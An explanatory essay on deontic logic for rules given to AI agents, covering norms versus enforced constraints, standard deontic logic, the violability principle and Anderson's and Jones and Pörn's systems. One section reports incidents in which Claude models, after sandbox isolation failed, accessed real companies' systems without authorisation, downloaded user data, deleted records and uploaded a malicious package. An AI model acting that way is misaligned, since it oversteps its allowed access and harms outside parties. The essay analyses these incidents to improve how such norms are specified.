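# Deontic logics for norms that AI agents can violate

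## What is a norm that an AI agent can break?

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition, such as those containing "must", "may" and "ought". The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally built an early system in 1926. McNamara's survey *Deontic Logic* reports that one could prove in Mally's system that whatever ought to be the case is the case, and vice versa. This made the system useless as a logic of duty, because no duty could ever be violated. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright revived the subject in 1951, and computer scientists began using it in the 1980s to describe how systems ought to behave.

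An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task, for instance a language model with access to a company's files and databases. Whoever deploys an agent gives it rules, many of which it can break. People need to write these rules in a form that can represent a case where a rule holds and the agent breaks it, and that lets someone other than the agent check whether this has happened.

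### Norms and enforced constraints

Suppose an agent looks after a customer database, and the company wants it to delete records only with a manager's approval. An administrator could make the database reject any delete command that lacks a manager's signature. If the check works as designed, the system's log will never contain an unapproved deletion. Alternatively, the administrator could let the agent delete any record but instruct it to do so only with approval. The log can then contain an unapproved deletion, which counts as a breach only because the instruction still applies when the agent disobeys it.

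The instruction is a norm, a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. A norm stays in force even when the agent breaks it. The signature check is an enforced constraint, a rule built into the system so that the forbidden action cannot occur.

The classic argument for giving norms a logic of their own comes from the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot. *Deontic logic in the representation of law* (1992) was written for people who build computer representations of legal texts and who disagreed about whether deontic logic had any part in the work. Jones and Sergot thought that many of them were wrongly focused on the surface wording of statutes. They argued that deontic logic in some form "needs to be taken seriously" whenever one has to make explicit, and then reason about, the difference between what ought to be the case and what is the case. A revised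 version, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995), applies the same test to the specification of computer systems.

Their main example was the library regulations at Imperial College. If a database contains the rule "every borrowed book comes back by its due date" as a plain statement, and also records a book that is a week late, the two contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the librarian would have to drop the rule or falsify the record. With an operator O for "it is obligatory that", the database can consistently hold both the obligation to return the book and the fact that the borrower has not returned it.

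Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, use employee records to distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. The rule that an employee's age never goes down is a hard constraint. A database that breaks it contains an error, and the software should refuse the entry. Many people also hold that an employee's salary should never go down, but salaries sometimes do, and a payroll system that refused to store a pay cut would hold incorrect data about the company. They call this kind of rule a soft constraint and conclude that the system must be able to represent a violation of it and signal it as one.

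Researchers on multi-agent systems, where several programs or people act in a shared environment, usually call enforced constraints "regimentation" and norms "regulation". *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits Jones and Sergot with bringing this distinction into the field, and remarks that a constraint no agent can violate looks less like a norm than like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. For example, a bank's software can make it impossible to overdraw an account, but nothing stops a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, so the bank can only make a rule against it.

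If a designer can guarantee that what happens always matches what should happen, ordinary logic is enough and deontic operators are unnecessary. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers can rarely guarantee this, because a list of constraints that covers every desirable and undesirable situation is feasible only in small, controlled environments. Some things are also outside the designer's control. A library has no control over the borrower. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* (Artikis, Sergot and Pitt) points out that the members of an electronic market may fail to conform to its norms, or may choose not to. Sometimes we would also want the agent to break the rule. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a robot guide dog that should obey its user's commands. The user says "forward" because the pedestrian light is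 green, but the robot detects a car running the red light and moves the other way.

There is still a case for enforcement. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, note the common assumption that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and efficient. Policy makers often favour regimentation because agents make mistakes, but policy makers make mistakes too, and they have to set their rules before they know all the circumstances. For record deletion, the signature check still seems the better choice, since it takes little effort and a company would be foolish to do without it. But the check can fail. If it does, an unapproved deletion becomes possible, and the norm is the only standard left for judging the agent's conduct.

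### What happened when a constraint failed in 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude language models gained unauthorised access to outside parties' real systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine from which to retrieve a secret. Isolation from the internet was meant to be an enforced constraint, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It had recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the company's systems were reachable from the exercise network.

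All four prompts stated that Claude had no access to the internet, and none stated which systems were in scope. "You have no internet access" describes an enforced constraint. Once the constraint has failed, the sentence is false and gives no guidance. A sentence such as "you must not touch any system outside the exercise" would have applied whether or not Claude could reach the internet.

There is some evidence that an explicit norm would have helped. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, was much harder to stop. It continued when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better instructions therefore cannot replace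 isolation, and Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic nonetheless writes in its assessment that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail", and "appropriately" can only refer to a standard that the agent can fail to meet.

It is safer to define a violation by the facts than by the agent's beliefs. A violation is then a situation in which an obligation holds and the thing it requires is false. Three of these incidents had already appeared in July, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic then attributed them mostly to operational failure, because the models seemed to believe that the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. A definition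 based on beliefs would raise the same problem every time someone checked for a violation. Whether the agent meant to break the norm is a separate question, and Slavkovik and colleagues call intentional violations "disobedience".

### Possible worlds

To write the deletion rule in logic, let d stand for "the agent deletes the records", a for "the deletion has approval" and s for "the agent sends a report". All three concern a single episode, with one set of records and one manager. Whether a is true depends on whether the manager actually gave approval, not on what the agent believes. Logicians write ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". The formula d→a is false exactly when d is true and a is false.

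A possible world is a complete way things could go. In this example, worlds differ only in which of the three letters are true. Modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, adds two operators. For any formula φ, □φ means that φ holds in every world that is currently possible, and ◊φ means that φ holds in at least one of them. Each operator can be defined using the other, because φ is possible (◊φ) exactly when its negation is not necessary (¬□¬φ).

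These two operators are enough to describe the signature check. While the check works, no open situation contains a deletion without approval, so □(d→a) is true. If it breaks, such a situation becomes open, and ◊(d∧¬a) is true. The agent's actual situation is always one of the open ones, so □φ → φ holds. We can therefore infer from a working check that the deletion, if it took place, had approval.

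Obligation resembles necessity in many ways, which is why von Wright and others modelled obligation on necessity. Oφ means "φ is obligatory", Pφ means "φ is permitted" and Fφ means "φ is forbidden". Pφ is ¬O¬φ, so a thing is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, just as a thing is possible if its opposite is not necessary. Fφ is O¬φ. McNamara sets out these parallels and shows where they stop. It is part of the meaning of necessity that whatever is necessary is true, but Oφ does not imply φ, because people violate obligations.

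The operator has to range over a different set of worlds. The chapter *Deontic Logic* in the textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic* calls a world ideal, relative to some norms, if everything that happens in it conforms to those norms. Something is obligatory if it is the case in all ideal worlds, and permitted if it is the case in at least one. This definition does not require the actual world to be ideal.

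Norms differ from place to place. The chapter imagines a world whose traffic laws require cyclists to wear top hats. A cyclist without a top hat breaks that world's law but not ours. Similarly, one company may let its agent delete freely and another may not. Logicians therefore replace the single fixed set of ideal worlds with an accessibility relation R between worlds, where wRv means that everything in world v conforms to the norms in force at world w.

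### Standard deontic logic

These ideas make up standard deontic logic, or SDL. Its models (mathematical structures, with no connection to language models) have three parts: a set W of worlds, the relation R, and a valuation V that fixes which letters are true in which world. The truth condition for obligation is

Oφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that wRv.

The only requirement on R is seriality, which means that for every world w there is at least one world v with wRv. All the norms at w can therefore be satisfied together. Without seriality, a world might have no ideal worlds. Every formula Oφ would then be true there, because there would be no counterexample, and every Pφ would be false, so everything would be obligatory and nothing permitted.

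The same logic has a description by axioms and rules, which makes no mention of worlds. Meyer and colleagues give it in essentially this form:

- All tautologies of propositional logic are axioms.
- Axiom K: O(φ→ψ) → (Oφ→Oψ).
- Axiom D: Oφ → Pφ.
- Modus ponens: from φ and φ→ψ, infer ψ.
- Necessitation: if φ is a theorem, then so is Oφ.

Axiom K lets us reason inside the scope of obligation. Suppose the agent ought to delete only with approval, O(d→a), and also ought to delete these records, Od, perhaps because a customer asked. Then by K, the deletion ought to have approval, Oa. This follows from the truth condition, because if d→a and d are both true in every ideal world, so is a.

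Axiom D, Oφ → Pφ, excludes norms that contradict each other, so Oφ and O¬φ cannot both be true. Meyer and colleagues write it as ¬O⊥, where ⊥ is any contradiction. The two versions are equivalent given the other principles. If Oφ and O¬φ were both true, K and necessitation would yield O⊥, so ¬O⊥ rules out the same pair. In the models, D corresponds to seriality.

Necessitation applies to theorems, which are true in every world of every model, and not to facts that happen to be true. If it applied to such facts, an unapproved deletion would make it obligatory to delete without approval. The rule also makes trivial truths such as d∨¬d obligatory. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) notes that von Wright rejected this result.

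A formula is a theorem of SDL if and only if it is true at every world of every model whose relation is serial. SDL is also called KD, after its two axioms. It is a normal modal logic, which means that it has axiom K and the necessitation rule and gets its meaning from an accessibility relation. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call the "standard" in its name a misnomer, since people in the field no longer treat SDL as the standard. They still describe the other systems by comparison with it.

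### A violation in two worlds

The main norm of the example is O(d→a), which means it is obligatory that if the agent deletes the records, the deletion has approval. It is equivalent to F(d∧¬a), which forbids deletion without approval. Strictly, the formula is a statement about the norm. Broersen and colleagues point out that, on the usual view, a norm such as "don't delete without approval" is neither true nor false, while the statement that the norms in force require something can be true or false. A checker works with the statement.

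To see that SDL lets an agent break this norm, take a model with two worlds, w and v. In w the agent deletes the records without approval, so d is true and a is false. In v the agent has no approval and doesn't delete the records, so d and a are both false. Let v be the only ideal world relative to each of the two worlds, so that wRv and vRv. The relation R is serial because each world has an ideal world relative to it.

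The only world accessible from w is v, where d is false and d→a is therefore true, so O(d→a) is true at w. But d→a is false at w, because the agent deletes there without approval. Thus O(d→a) ∧ ¬(d→a) is true at w, which is a violation as defined above. The model's relation is serial, so this is a counterexample to Oφ → φ in SDL. Making that principle valid would require every world to be ideal by its own norms (wRw for every w). That would restore half of Mally's result, and any record of a violation would be inconsistent with the norm violated.

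The two-world model is enough to prove the point, but it is too small to represent the norm faithfully. The agent deletes nothing in v, the only ideal world, so O¬d is also true, as if the company had banned deletion outright. A better model has a world for each combination of d and a. The norm sorts these worlds as follows.

| d | a | What happens | d→a | Under the norm O(d→a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
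| true | true | The agent deletes with approval | true | complies |
| true | false | The agent deletes without approval | false | **violation** |
| false | true | The agent has approval and leaves the records alone | true | complies |
| false | false | There is no approval and no deletion | true | complies |

Suppose the three complying worlds are ideal from every world. Then O(d→a) is true at all four worlds, including the one where the agent breaks it. O¬d is now false because one ideal world contains a deletion, and Od is false because the other two don't. The agent therefore has no duty to delete and no general duty to refrain from deleting. No one has a duty to approve, either.

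In the four-world model, Pd is true everywhere, even at the world where the agent deletes without approval, because there is an ideal world in which it deletes with approval. A checker could misread Pd as "this agent may delete now". To find out whether the agent may delete without approval, the checker needs P(d∧¬a), which is false everywhere.

In conversation, however, most people would say that an agent without approval simply may not delete, and that one with approval may. The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* captures this by having the accessible worlds keep the relevant circumstances of the starting world. In its example, a passer-by ought to rescue a drowning child. There are perfectly ideal worlds in which no child ever fell into the water, but they are irrelevant to someone standing at the pond. If we treat the manager's decision as a circumstance of this kind, then where the manager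 has refused, the only ideal world left is the one with no approval and no deletion, so O¬d is true and the agent must not delete. Where the manager has agreed, Pd is true. The drawback is that O¬a is also true where the manager has refused, so it "ought" to be the case that there is no approval, merely because that is already settled.

The example's second norm is that an agent that deletes without approval must send a report (s). The letters d, a and s have eight combinations of true and false, and this norm applies only in the two where d is true and a is false. The agent has broken the first norm in both, and if s is also false, it has broken the second as well. A duty that begins with a breach is awkward to write in SDL, so it can stay in English for now. With a signature check that never failed, this duty would never apply.

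## Must every obligation be possible to violate?

If the signature check never fails, the agent cannot delete records without approval, whatever its instructions are. One version of the violability principle implies that the agent then has no obligation to refrain from doing so, because something can be obligatory only if it can fail to happen.

Logicians state the principle in two strengths. The weaker version is a rule about logical truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Violability Puzzle*, a supplement to McNamara's survey, gives it in essentially this form:

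If φ is a theorem, then so is ¬Oφ.

The rule applies to sentences such as d∨¬d, "the agent deletes the records or it doesn't". The stronger version is an axiom. Van Berkel and Lyon, in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, a paper for the DEON 2020 conference, state it for the obligations of a particular agent. Without the reference to the agent, it is

Oφ → ◊¬φ.

If every obligation must be possible to violate, then φ is obligatory only if φ is false in at least one open situation. Equivalently, □φ → ¬Oφ, so nothing inevitable is obligatory.

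The axiom is stronger than the rule. It implies the rule because a logical truth holds in every situation, so if φ is a theorem then □φ is one too, and the axiom gives ¬Oφ. The deletion norm shows that the rule does not imply the axiom. Since d→a is not a logical truth, the rule permits O(d→a) even while the signature check works. But a working check makes □(d→a) true, and the axiom then gives ¬O(d→a).

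### From 1951 to 1963

Von Wright met the problem in his 1951 paper *Deontic Logic*. He applied "obligatory" and "permitted" to kinds of act rather than to propositions. He broke a complex act into simple alternatives and counted it as permitted if at least one of them was permitted. A contradictory act, such as smoking and not smoking, has no alternatives, so one could argue that it is never permitted and that its opposite, smoking or not smoking, is always obligatory.

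Von Wright adopted a Principle of Deontic Contingency, which holds that a tautologous act (one that the agent performs whatever he does) is not necessarily obligatory, and that a contradictory act is not necessarily forbidden. Every logical truth is necessary, but people do not know every logical truth, and he asked whether obligation resembles necessity or knowledge in this respect. He adopted the principle because he found no clear answer in ordinary language and could not think of a logical argument against permitting a contradictory act.

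This is weaker than the violability rule. It means that O(d∨¬d) is not a theorem, but some code of conduct could still make it true. The violability rule makes O(d∨¬d) false under every code. Van Berkel and Lyon trace the principle of "no vacuous obligations" back to von Wright's early work, but his 1951 wording does not rule out such obligations.

The American logician Alan Ross Anderson wanted to define obligation in terms of necessity. In a 1956 report for the US Office of Naval Research, he restricted obligation and permission to contingent propositions, which are neither necessary nor impossible. *Anderson's Restriction of Deontic Modalities to Contingent Propositions* (2017) calls this a more radical solution than von Wright's, and remarks that it has received little attention even though people rarely reason about duties to do the inevitable or the impossible. *Deontic modality based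 on preference* (2014) develops a later logic with the same restriction. One attraction of the restriction is that a duty to do a thing and a duty not to do it do not together imply a duty to do both at once.

By 1963 von Wright held a stronger view. In the chapter *Deontic Logic: Categorical Norms* of his book *Norm and Action*, he considers an order to open a closed window or leave it closed. Whoever receives this order obeys it whatever they do. Von Wright grants that it would do no harm to say such orders exist, but thinks it more appropriate to deny that they are orders. On his account, an order expresses a will to make someone do something, and nobody can make people do what they will necessarily do anyway. This decision removes eight of the 24 elementary commands and permissions that his system builds from a single state of affairs, such as the window's being open.

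Von Wright's examples are all logical truths. Van Berkel and Lyon use ◊ for what can become actual at the present moment, so their axiom also covers things that are inevitable only because of present circumstances, such as a working signature check.

### Ought implies can

Philosophers have argued much more about a related principle, "ought implies can", which requires that compliance, rather than violation, be possible. Its formula, Oφ → ◊φ, differs from the violability axiom by one negation sign.

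The principle that every obligation can be violated doesn't imply "ought implies can", or follow from it. Belie (2007), in *Ought Implies May Not*, gives an example in each direction. An obligation to travel faster than light would break "ought implies can", though it is easy to violate. An obligation for all bachelors to be unmarried is possible to comply with but impossible to violate.

The two principles are easy to confuse when the norm is a prohibition. The deletion norm forbids d∧¬a, an unapproved deletion. "Ought implies can" requires that the agent be able to avoid such a deletion, and being able to leave the records alone is enough for that. The violability axiom requires that an unapproved deletion be possible. People who think it only makes sense to forbid what someone could do are therefore relying on violability, even if they call it "ought implies can".

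Van Berkel and Lyon treat violability as one of ten readings of "ought implies can" and decline to choose between them. Violability alone is a weak requirement, they note, since an order to cause a lunar eclipse meets it even though the agent can't carry out the order. Their principle of "ought implies opportunity", Oφ → (◊φ∧◊¬φ), requires that both fulfilling and violating the obligation be possible. The violation need not be the agent's doing. If the agent has to open a window, it is enough that a gust of wind could shut it. Stricter versions require that the agent itself be able to bring about the violation.

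An argument for "ought implies can" need not support the violability principle. In *Norms and Existence*, another chapter of *Norm and Action*, von Wright imagines an officer who orders a soldier who can't swim to swim across a river. A court might punish the soldier for not having learnt, but von Wright argues that it cannot punish him for disobedience, because there can be disobedience only where obedience is possible. The violability principle needs the less obvious converse, that there can be obedience only where disobedience is possible. Much of the appeal of "ought implies can" comes from the thought that it releases people from impossible demands. Punishing the soldier for not doing what he couldn't do would be unfair, but an order he couldn't help obeying would do him no injustice, so violability needs separate arguments.

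### Why accept the principle?

The basic argument is that a standard has to separate some conduct from other conduct. Huck Hodge's essay *On Tautology and Obligation* (2024) argues that an ethical command directs us to make the world better than it is, so if the world could not be otherwise, there would be no right or wrong action.

Under the norm O(d→a), three of the four combinations of d and a comply and one violates. All four satisfy the formula d∨¬d. A checker who tested an agent against that formula would correctly report full compliance for every log, even if the agent had deleted the entire database, so the report would be useless.

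Norms can also become unbreakable by accident. Suppose a bug makes the database's approval field always read "yes", and an administrator writes the deletion rule to check that field rather than the manager's actual decision. Every deletion then complies, including those that no manager knew about. The weaker version of the violability principle would not rule out this rule, because the rule is not a logical truth. The axiom would, because no open situation contains a violation. Even someone who doubts that the axiom is a truth about obligation could use it as a test. Before the agent starts work, they could ask for an example of a log that would break the rule.

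Belie offers a different argument, based on a remark by the logician Peter Schotch. Whatever is praiseworthy could have been otherwise, since nobody praises a truth of arithmetic. Whatever is obligatory deserves some praise when someone does it. Therefore whatever is obligatory could have been otherwise.

The argument is valid, but both premises are doubtful. Belie's example of an everyday duty is returning rented videos on time, which deserves little praise at best. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* challenges the premise that praise requires an alternative. It describes people who act for their own reasons, unaware that something would have made them act the same way if they had wavered. They could not have done otherwise, yet they seem responsible for what they did. A signature check works in roughly this way. An agent that asks for approval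 before every deletion, unaware that the database would reject an unapproved one, seems to deserve as much credit as an agent that does the same on an unprotected database.

### Why reject it?

One reply is that vacuous obligations do no harm. In his course notes, *Deontic Logic*, Gabriel Uzquiano suggests reading Oφ as "φ follows from what the norms require". Logical truths follow from anything, so they follow from the norms. On this reading, O(d∨¬d) doesn't mean that anyone has demanded anything, and a checker can skip it.

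This reply seems right about logical truths, and von Wright's remark that no harm would follow supports it. The principle also conflicts with the inference rules of SDL, and if logical truths are not obligatory, then contradictions are permitted by the definition of P. But the reply works by changing what O means. A company that wants a list of the rules it has given its agent, rather than everything that follows from them, still has a reason to leave out the unbreakable ones.

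A more serious objection concerns agents that cannot do wrong. Kant held that a holy will, such as God's, has no obligations. *On Tautology and Obligation* explains that, on this view, human beings have to constrain their inclinations to fit the moral law, and can fail. A holy will has no contrary inclinations and by its nature does what is morally necessary, so it makes no sense to speak of its duty. Kant accepted this, but it can also count against the violability principle, which implies that an agent could lose its duties by becoming good enough.

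The case is more realistic for software. Suppose engineers prove that an agent will never delete records without approval. An older, less reliable agent has the same instruction and works on the same database, which has no signature check. If the proof removes the obligation, the company has to say that its rule applies only to the less reliable agent.

### Possible for whom?

Whether the proof removes the obligation depends on which situations ◊ ranges over. The fewer there are, the harder it is for ◊¬φ to be true, so the axiom excludes more obligations. ◊ could range over at least three sets of situations: those this trained policy will bring about, those the interface allows, and those any admissible agent could bring about.

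A policy here is whatever determines the agent's next action from the information it has received. If ◊ ranges over what the policy will do, the proof shows that no open situation contains an unapproved deletion. □(d→a) is then true, so by the axiom the obligation lapses. The engineers wanted to show that the agent always meets its obligation, which is O(d→a) ∧ □(d→a), but they can't describe their result this way because the axiom makes the formula a contradiction. A checker would also have to find out whether the agent ever breaks the rule before establishing whether the rule applies to the agent.

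The problem is worse in the extreme case where the policy is deterministic and its inputs are fixed, so that only the actual situation is possible. Then ◊¬φ is true exactly when φ is false, and the axiom becomes Oφ → ¬φ, which means that every obligation is violated. "Ought implies can" becomes Oφ → φ, so anyone who accepts both principles must conclude that nothing is obligatory. Belie presents the same result as a problem about free will: if determinism means that no one could have done otherwise, and obligation requires that they could have, then no one has any obligations.

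Von Wright dealt with a similar difficulty in *Norms and Existence*. Suppose someone receives an order, tries to carry it out and fails. If "can" meant success on that occasion, "ought implies can" would entail that the order never existed. Von Wright concluded that "can" must refer to a general ability to do that kind of thing. If ◊ ranges over what the policy will do, the norm instead fails to exist when the agent reliably complies. The remedy is the same, in that the possibility of violation must not depend on how this particular agent behaves.

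It is better to define ◊ by the interface, so that it covers every possible result of the commands the database accepts, regardless of which ones the agent tends to send. If the database doesn't check for a signature, it accepts an unapproved delete command, so ◊(d∧¬a) is true and the axiom does not rule out the reliable agent's obligation. A checker can establish this from the database's access settings, without information about the agent's training.

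While the signature check works, ◊(d∧¬a) is false and the obligation lapses. This fits the distinction between norms and enforced constraints. But if the check breaks, the axiom only stops ruling out the obligation and doesn't create one, so someone must already have given the agent a norm that applies in that case. One solution is to write the norm about something the agent can still do wrong. The agent can send an unapproved delete command even if the database will reject it. "You must not send a delete command without approval" can therefore be violated while the check works, and the rejected commands in the log are evidence of violations.

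The third option is to let ◊ range over what any admissible agent could do, meaning any agent the company might give this job, on any database where the job exists. A general rule such as "agents must not delete customer records without approval" then applies to an agent behind a signature check as long as another agent could break the rule on a database without one. This is close to von Wright's general ability, which a person keeps even when something prevents them from using it on a particular occasion. *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) takes a stricter view of "ought implies can", in which an obligation requires both the ability and the opportunity to comply at the time. If an obligation also required the opportunity to violate it, a working check would remove the obligation, as it does when ◊ ranges over the interface.

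The table shows whether the deletion norm counts as violable in each case.

| Situation | What this policy will do | What the interface allows | What any admissible agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sometimes deletes without approval, and there is no signature check | violable | violable | violable |
| Engineers have proved that the agent never does so, and there is no signature check | not violable | violable | violable |
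| The signature check works | not violable | not violable | violable, if another database lacks the check |

Von Wright treated adopting "ought implies can" as a decision about how to shape the concept of a norm, and judged the principle by how well it served his purposes. We can treat the requirement that obligations be violable the same way. If the purpose is to check whether an agent complies, ◊ should not range over what the trained policy will do, because whether a violation is possible would then depend on the behavior being checked. Letting ◊ range over what the interface allows suits a company deciding whether one database needs a norm in addition to its enforced constraints, while a wider range suits a rule that many agents share and that must still apply when any one of them changes.

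The wider range works only if the company's criteria for admitting agents don't depend on the norm. If the company admits only agents proven never to delete without approval, no admissible agent can violate the norm, and the obligation lapses for all of them, as it did for the single reliable agent.

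## Can normal modal logic express violable obligations?

Standard deontic logic (SDL) lets an agent violate a norm such as O(d→a), but it also contains obligations that no agent could violate, such as O(d∨¬d). Adding the violability principle to SDL as a rule produces a contradiction, and a smaller change to SDL leaves a logic in which nothing is obligatory.

### The clash

Let ⊤ stand for any logical truth, such as d∨¬d. Since ⊤ is a theorem, necessitation gives O⊤. The violability rule (if φ is a theorem, then so is ¬Oφ) gives ¬O⊤. A logic with both rules therefore proves a contradiction, and hence every formula. The stronger axiom Oφ → ◊¬φ leads to the same contradiction because it implies the violability rule.

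Changing the accessibility relation doesn't remove the conflict. If Oφ means that φ is true in every ideal world, then O⊤ is true whichever worlds are ideal, even if none are. The conflict therefore affects every normal modal logic, with or without axiom D.

The obvious response is to drop necessitation. Warmke sketches one way to do this in *From Ideal Worlds to Ideality*, replacing the set of ideal worlds with the property of being an ideal world. On this account, φ is obligatory if being such that φ is part of that property. An amended version of the theory no longer makes every logical truth obligatory.

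But dropping necessitation is not enough if the logic keeps monotonicity, the rule that if φ implies ψ, then Oφ implies Oψ. SDL derives this rule from necessitation and K: if φ→ψ is a theorem, then so is O(φ→ψ), and K turns that into Oφ→Oψ. A logic without necessitation can still adopt monotonicity as a rule in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what then happens to any obligation Oφ:

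1. φ→⊤ is a theorem, because everything implies a logical truth.
2. By monotonicity, Oφ→O⊤ is a theorem.
3. By the violability rule, ¬O⊤ is a theorem.
4. Therefore ¬Oφ is a theorem.

Since φ could be any formula, nothing is obligatory. In the running example, O(d→a) implies O(d∨¬d), so anyone who denies that the agent has a duty to "delete or not delete" must also deny that it has a duty to delete only with approval.

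A logic of violable obligations must therefore restrict monotonicity as well as necessitation. There are also independent reasons to doubt monotonicity. According to Hilpinen and McNamara's historical survey *Deontic Logic*, medieval philosophers gave counterexamples to it, and so in effect denied that the logic of obligation is normal.

Still, normal logics are well understood, and theorem-proving software exists for them. Three repairs keep a normal logic as the base and define obligation in terms of its operators.

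### Anderson's violation constant

In the 1950s Anderson and the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger independently defined obligation in terms of necessity. Leibniz had suggested something similar in the seventeenth century, when he described the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do. Anderson used a constant V, a sentence with a fixed meaning (it has nothing to do with the valuation V of a model). He first read it as "the sanction has been invoked" or "there is a liability to sanction". His definition is

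Oφ = □(¬φ→V).

Thus φ is obligatory if V is true in every open situation where φ is false. A further axiom, ◊¬V, makes V avoidable. The deletion norm becomes □((d∧¬a)→V), which means that V is true in every open situation where an unapproved deletion occurs.

McNamara's *Deontic Logic* proves that all of SDL follows from these ingredients. If □φ also implies φ, as it does for the operators used here, Anderson's logic has a theorem that SDL lacks, O(Oφ→φ), which means that it ought to be the case that obligations are fulfilled. McNamara concludes that SDL is too weak if the most plausible version of Anderson's logic is right.

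V is also true whenever a norm is broken, since Oφ and ¬φ together imply V. Its meaning is less obvious when no sanctions have been mentioned. In *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, Lokhorst (2006) lists readings that logicians have given to ¬V, including "the good thing", "what morality requires" and "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose", and remarks that most of them sound like poetry. Lokhorst shows that if the logic can also quantify over propositions, ¬V is equivalent to "all obligations are fulfilled". If V is false, no norm has been broken, because a broken norm implies V. Conversely, O¬V is a theorem because it is □(V→V), so if all obligations are fulfilled, this one is too, and V is false. V therefore means that some norm has been broken, but doesn't indicate which one.

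O⊤ is still a theorem. By Anderson's definition it is □(¬⊤→V), and ¬⊤→V is always true because ¬⊤ is always false. More generally, if φ holds in every open situation, so does ¬φ→V, which makes □φ→Oφ a theorem. The definition therefore turns every enforced constraint into a norm. For example, while the signature check works, it is obligatory not to delete without approval, even if the company has never issued such a rule. The violability axiom implies the opposite, □φ→¬Oφ.

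The result is worse in the extreme case, where only the actual situation is open. The axiom ◊¬V then makes V false in that situation, so □(¬φ→V) is true exactly when φ is true. Obligation and truth then coincide, as they did in Mally's system.

If we write Anderson's restriction of obligation to contingent propositions into the definition, φ is obligatory when □(¬φ→V), ◊φ and ◊¬φ are all true. The clause ◊φ is redundant. Since V is avoidable, V is false in some open situation, and □(¬φ→V) requires φ to be true there. Adding ◊¬φ invalidates both O⊤ and the inference from □φ to Oφ.

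Anderson restricted both obligation and permission to contingent propositions, so a contradiction is neither permitted nor forbidden, and "permitted" no longer means just "not forbidden". Pascucci's study *Anderson’s Restriction of Deontic Modalities to Contingent Propositions* classifies the properties that the restricted operators have in different normal logics of necessity.

*Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst 2008) describes another approach, which Anderson tried in 1967. He dropped the box and defined Oφ as ¬φ→V, where the arrow is now relevant implication, under which a formula implies only what it has some connection with. A norm about email no longer implies O(d∨¬d), because email has nothing to do with deletion. But a norm can still imply that a logical truth on its own subject is obligatory. Relevant logic keeps the theorems φ∨¬φ and φ→(φ∨¬φ), and Anderson's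 operator is still monotonic, so Oφ implies O(φ∨¬φ). If the violability rule makes O(φ∨¬φ) false, it makes Oφ false too.

### Jones and Pörn's sub-ideal worlds

*Ideality, sub-ideality and deontic logic* (Jones and Pörn, 1985) builds violability into the meaning of "ought". *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (Libal and Pascucci, 2018) explains the reasoning. Much of what is true in all ideal worlds has nothing to do with norms, such as the fact that it is either raining or not raining. An ought-statement should therefore describe something that is true in all ideal worlds but false in some sub-ideal world, where someone breaks at least one rule.

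Their models have two accessibility relations, one leading to ideal worlds and one to sub-ideal worlds. Every world has at least one of each, no world is both ideal and sub-ideal relative to the same world, and every world is either ideal or sub-ideal by its own norms. Let Oφ mean, as before, that φ holds in all ideal worlds, and let Bφ mean that φ holds in all sub-ideal ("below ideal") worlds. Both operators are normal. The definition of "ought" is

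Ought φ = Oφ ∧ ¬Bφ.

In the four-world model of the deletion norm, the three complying worlds are ideal and the world with the unapproved deletion is sub-ideal. The formula d→a holds in the ideal worlds and fails in the sub-ideal one, so Ought(d→a) is true. The formula d∨¬d holds in all four worlds, including the sub-ideal one, so Ought(d∨¬d) is false.

Hansson (1989), in *A note on the deontic system DL of Jones and Pörn*, criticised the system in two pages, and Jones and Pörn responded in the same issue of *Synthese* with *A rejoinder to Hansson* (1989). Libal and Pascucci give Hansson's point as a provable formula:

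(¬φ∧¬ψ) → (Ought φ → Ought(φ∨ψ)).

In the paper's example, Mark ought to post a letter but neither posts it nor burns it. The formula implies that he ought to post it or burn it. This is a version of a puzzle that the Danish philosopher Alf Ross raised in 1941 about deriving "post it or burn it" from "post it".

If Mark ought to post the letter but has neither posted nor burned it, the actual world is sub-ideal. "Mark posts the letter or burns it" is false there, so it fails in some sub-ideal world. It is true in every ideal world, because Mark posts the letter in all of them, so it meets both conditions for an ought. For an AI agent, the formula produces these extra obligations once the agent has broken a norm, which is when a checker is most interested.

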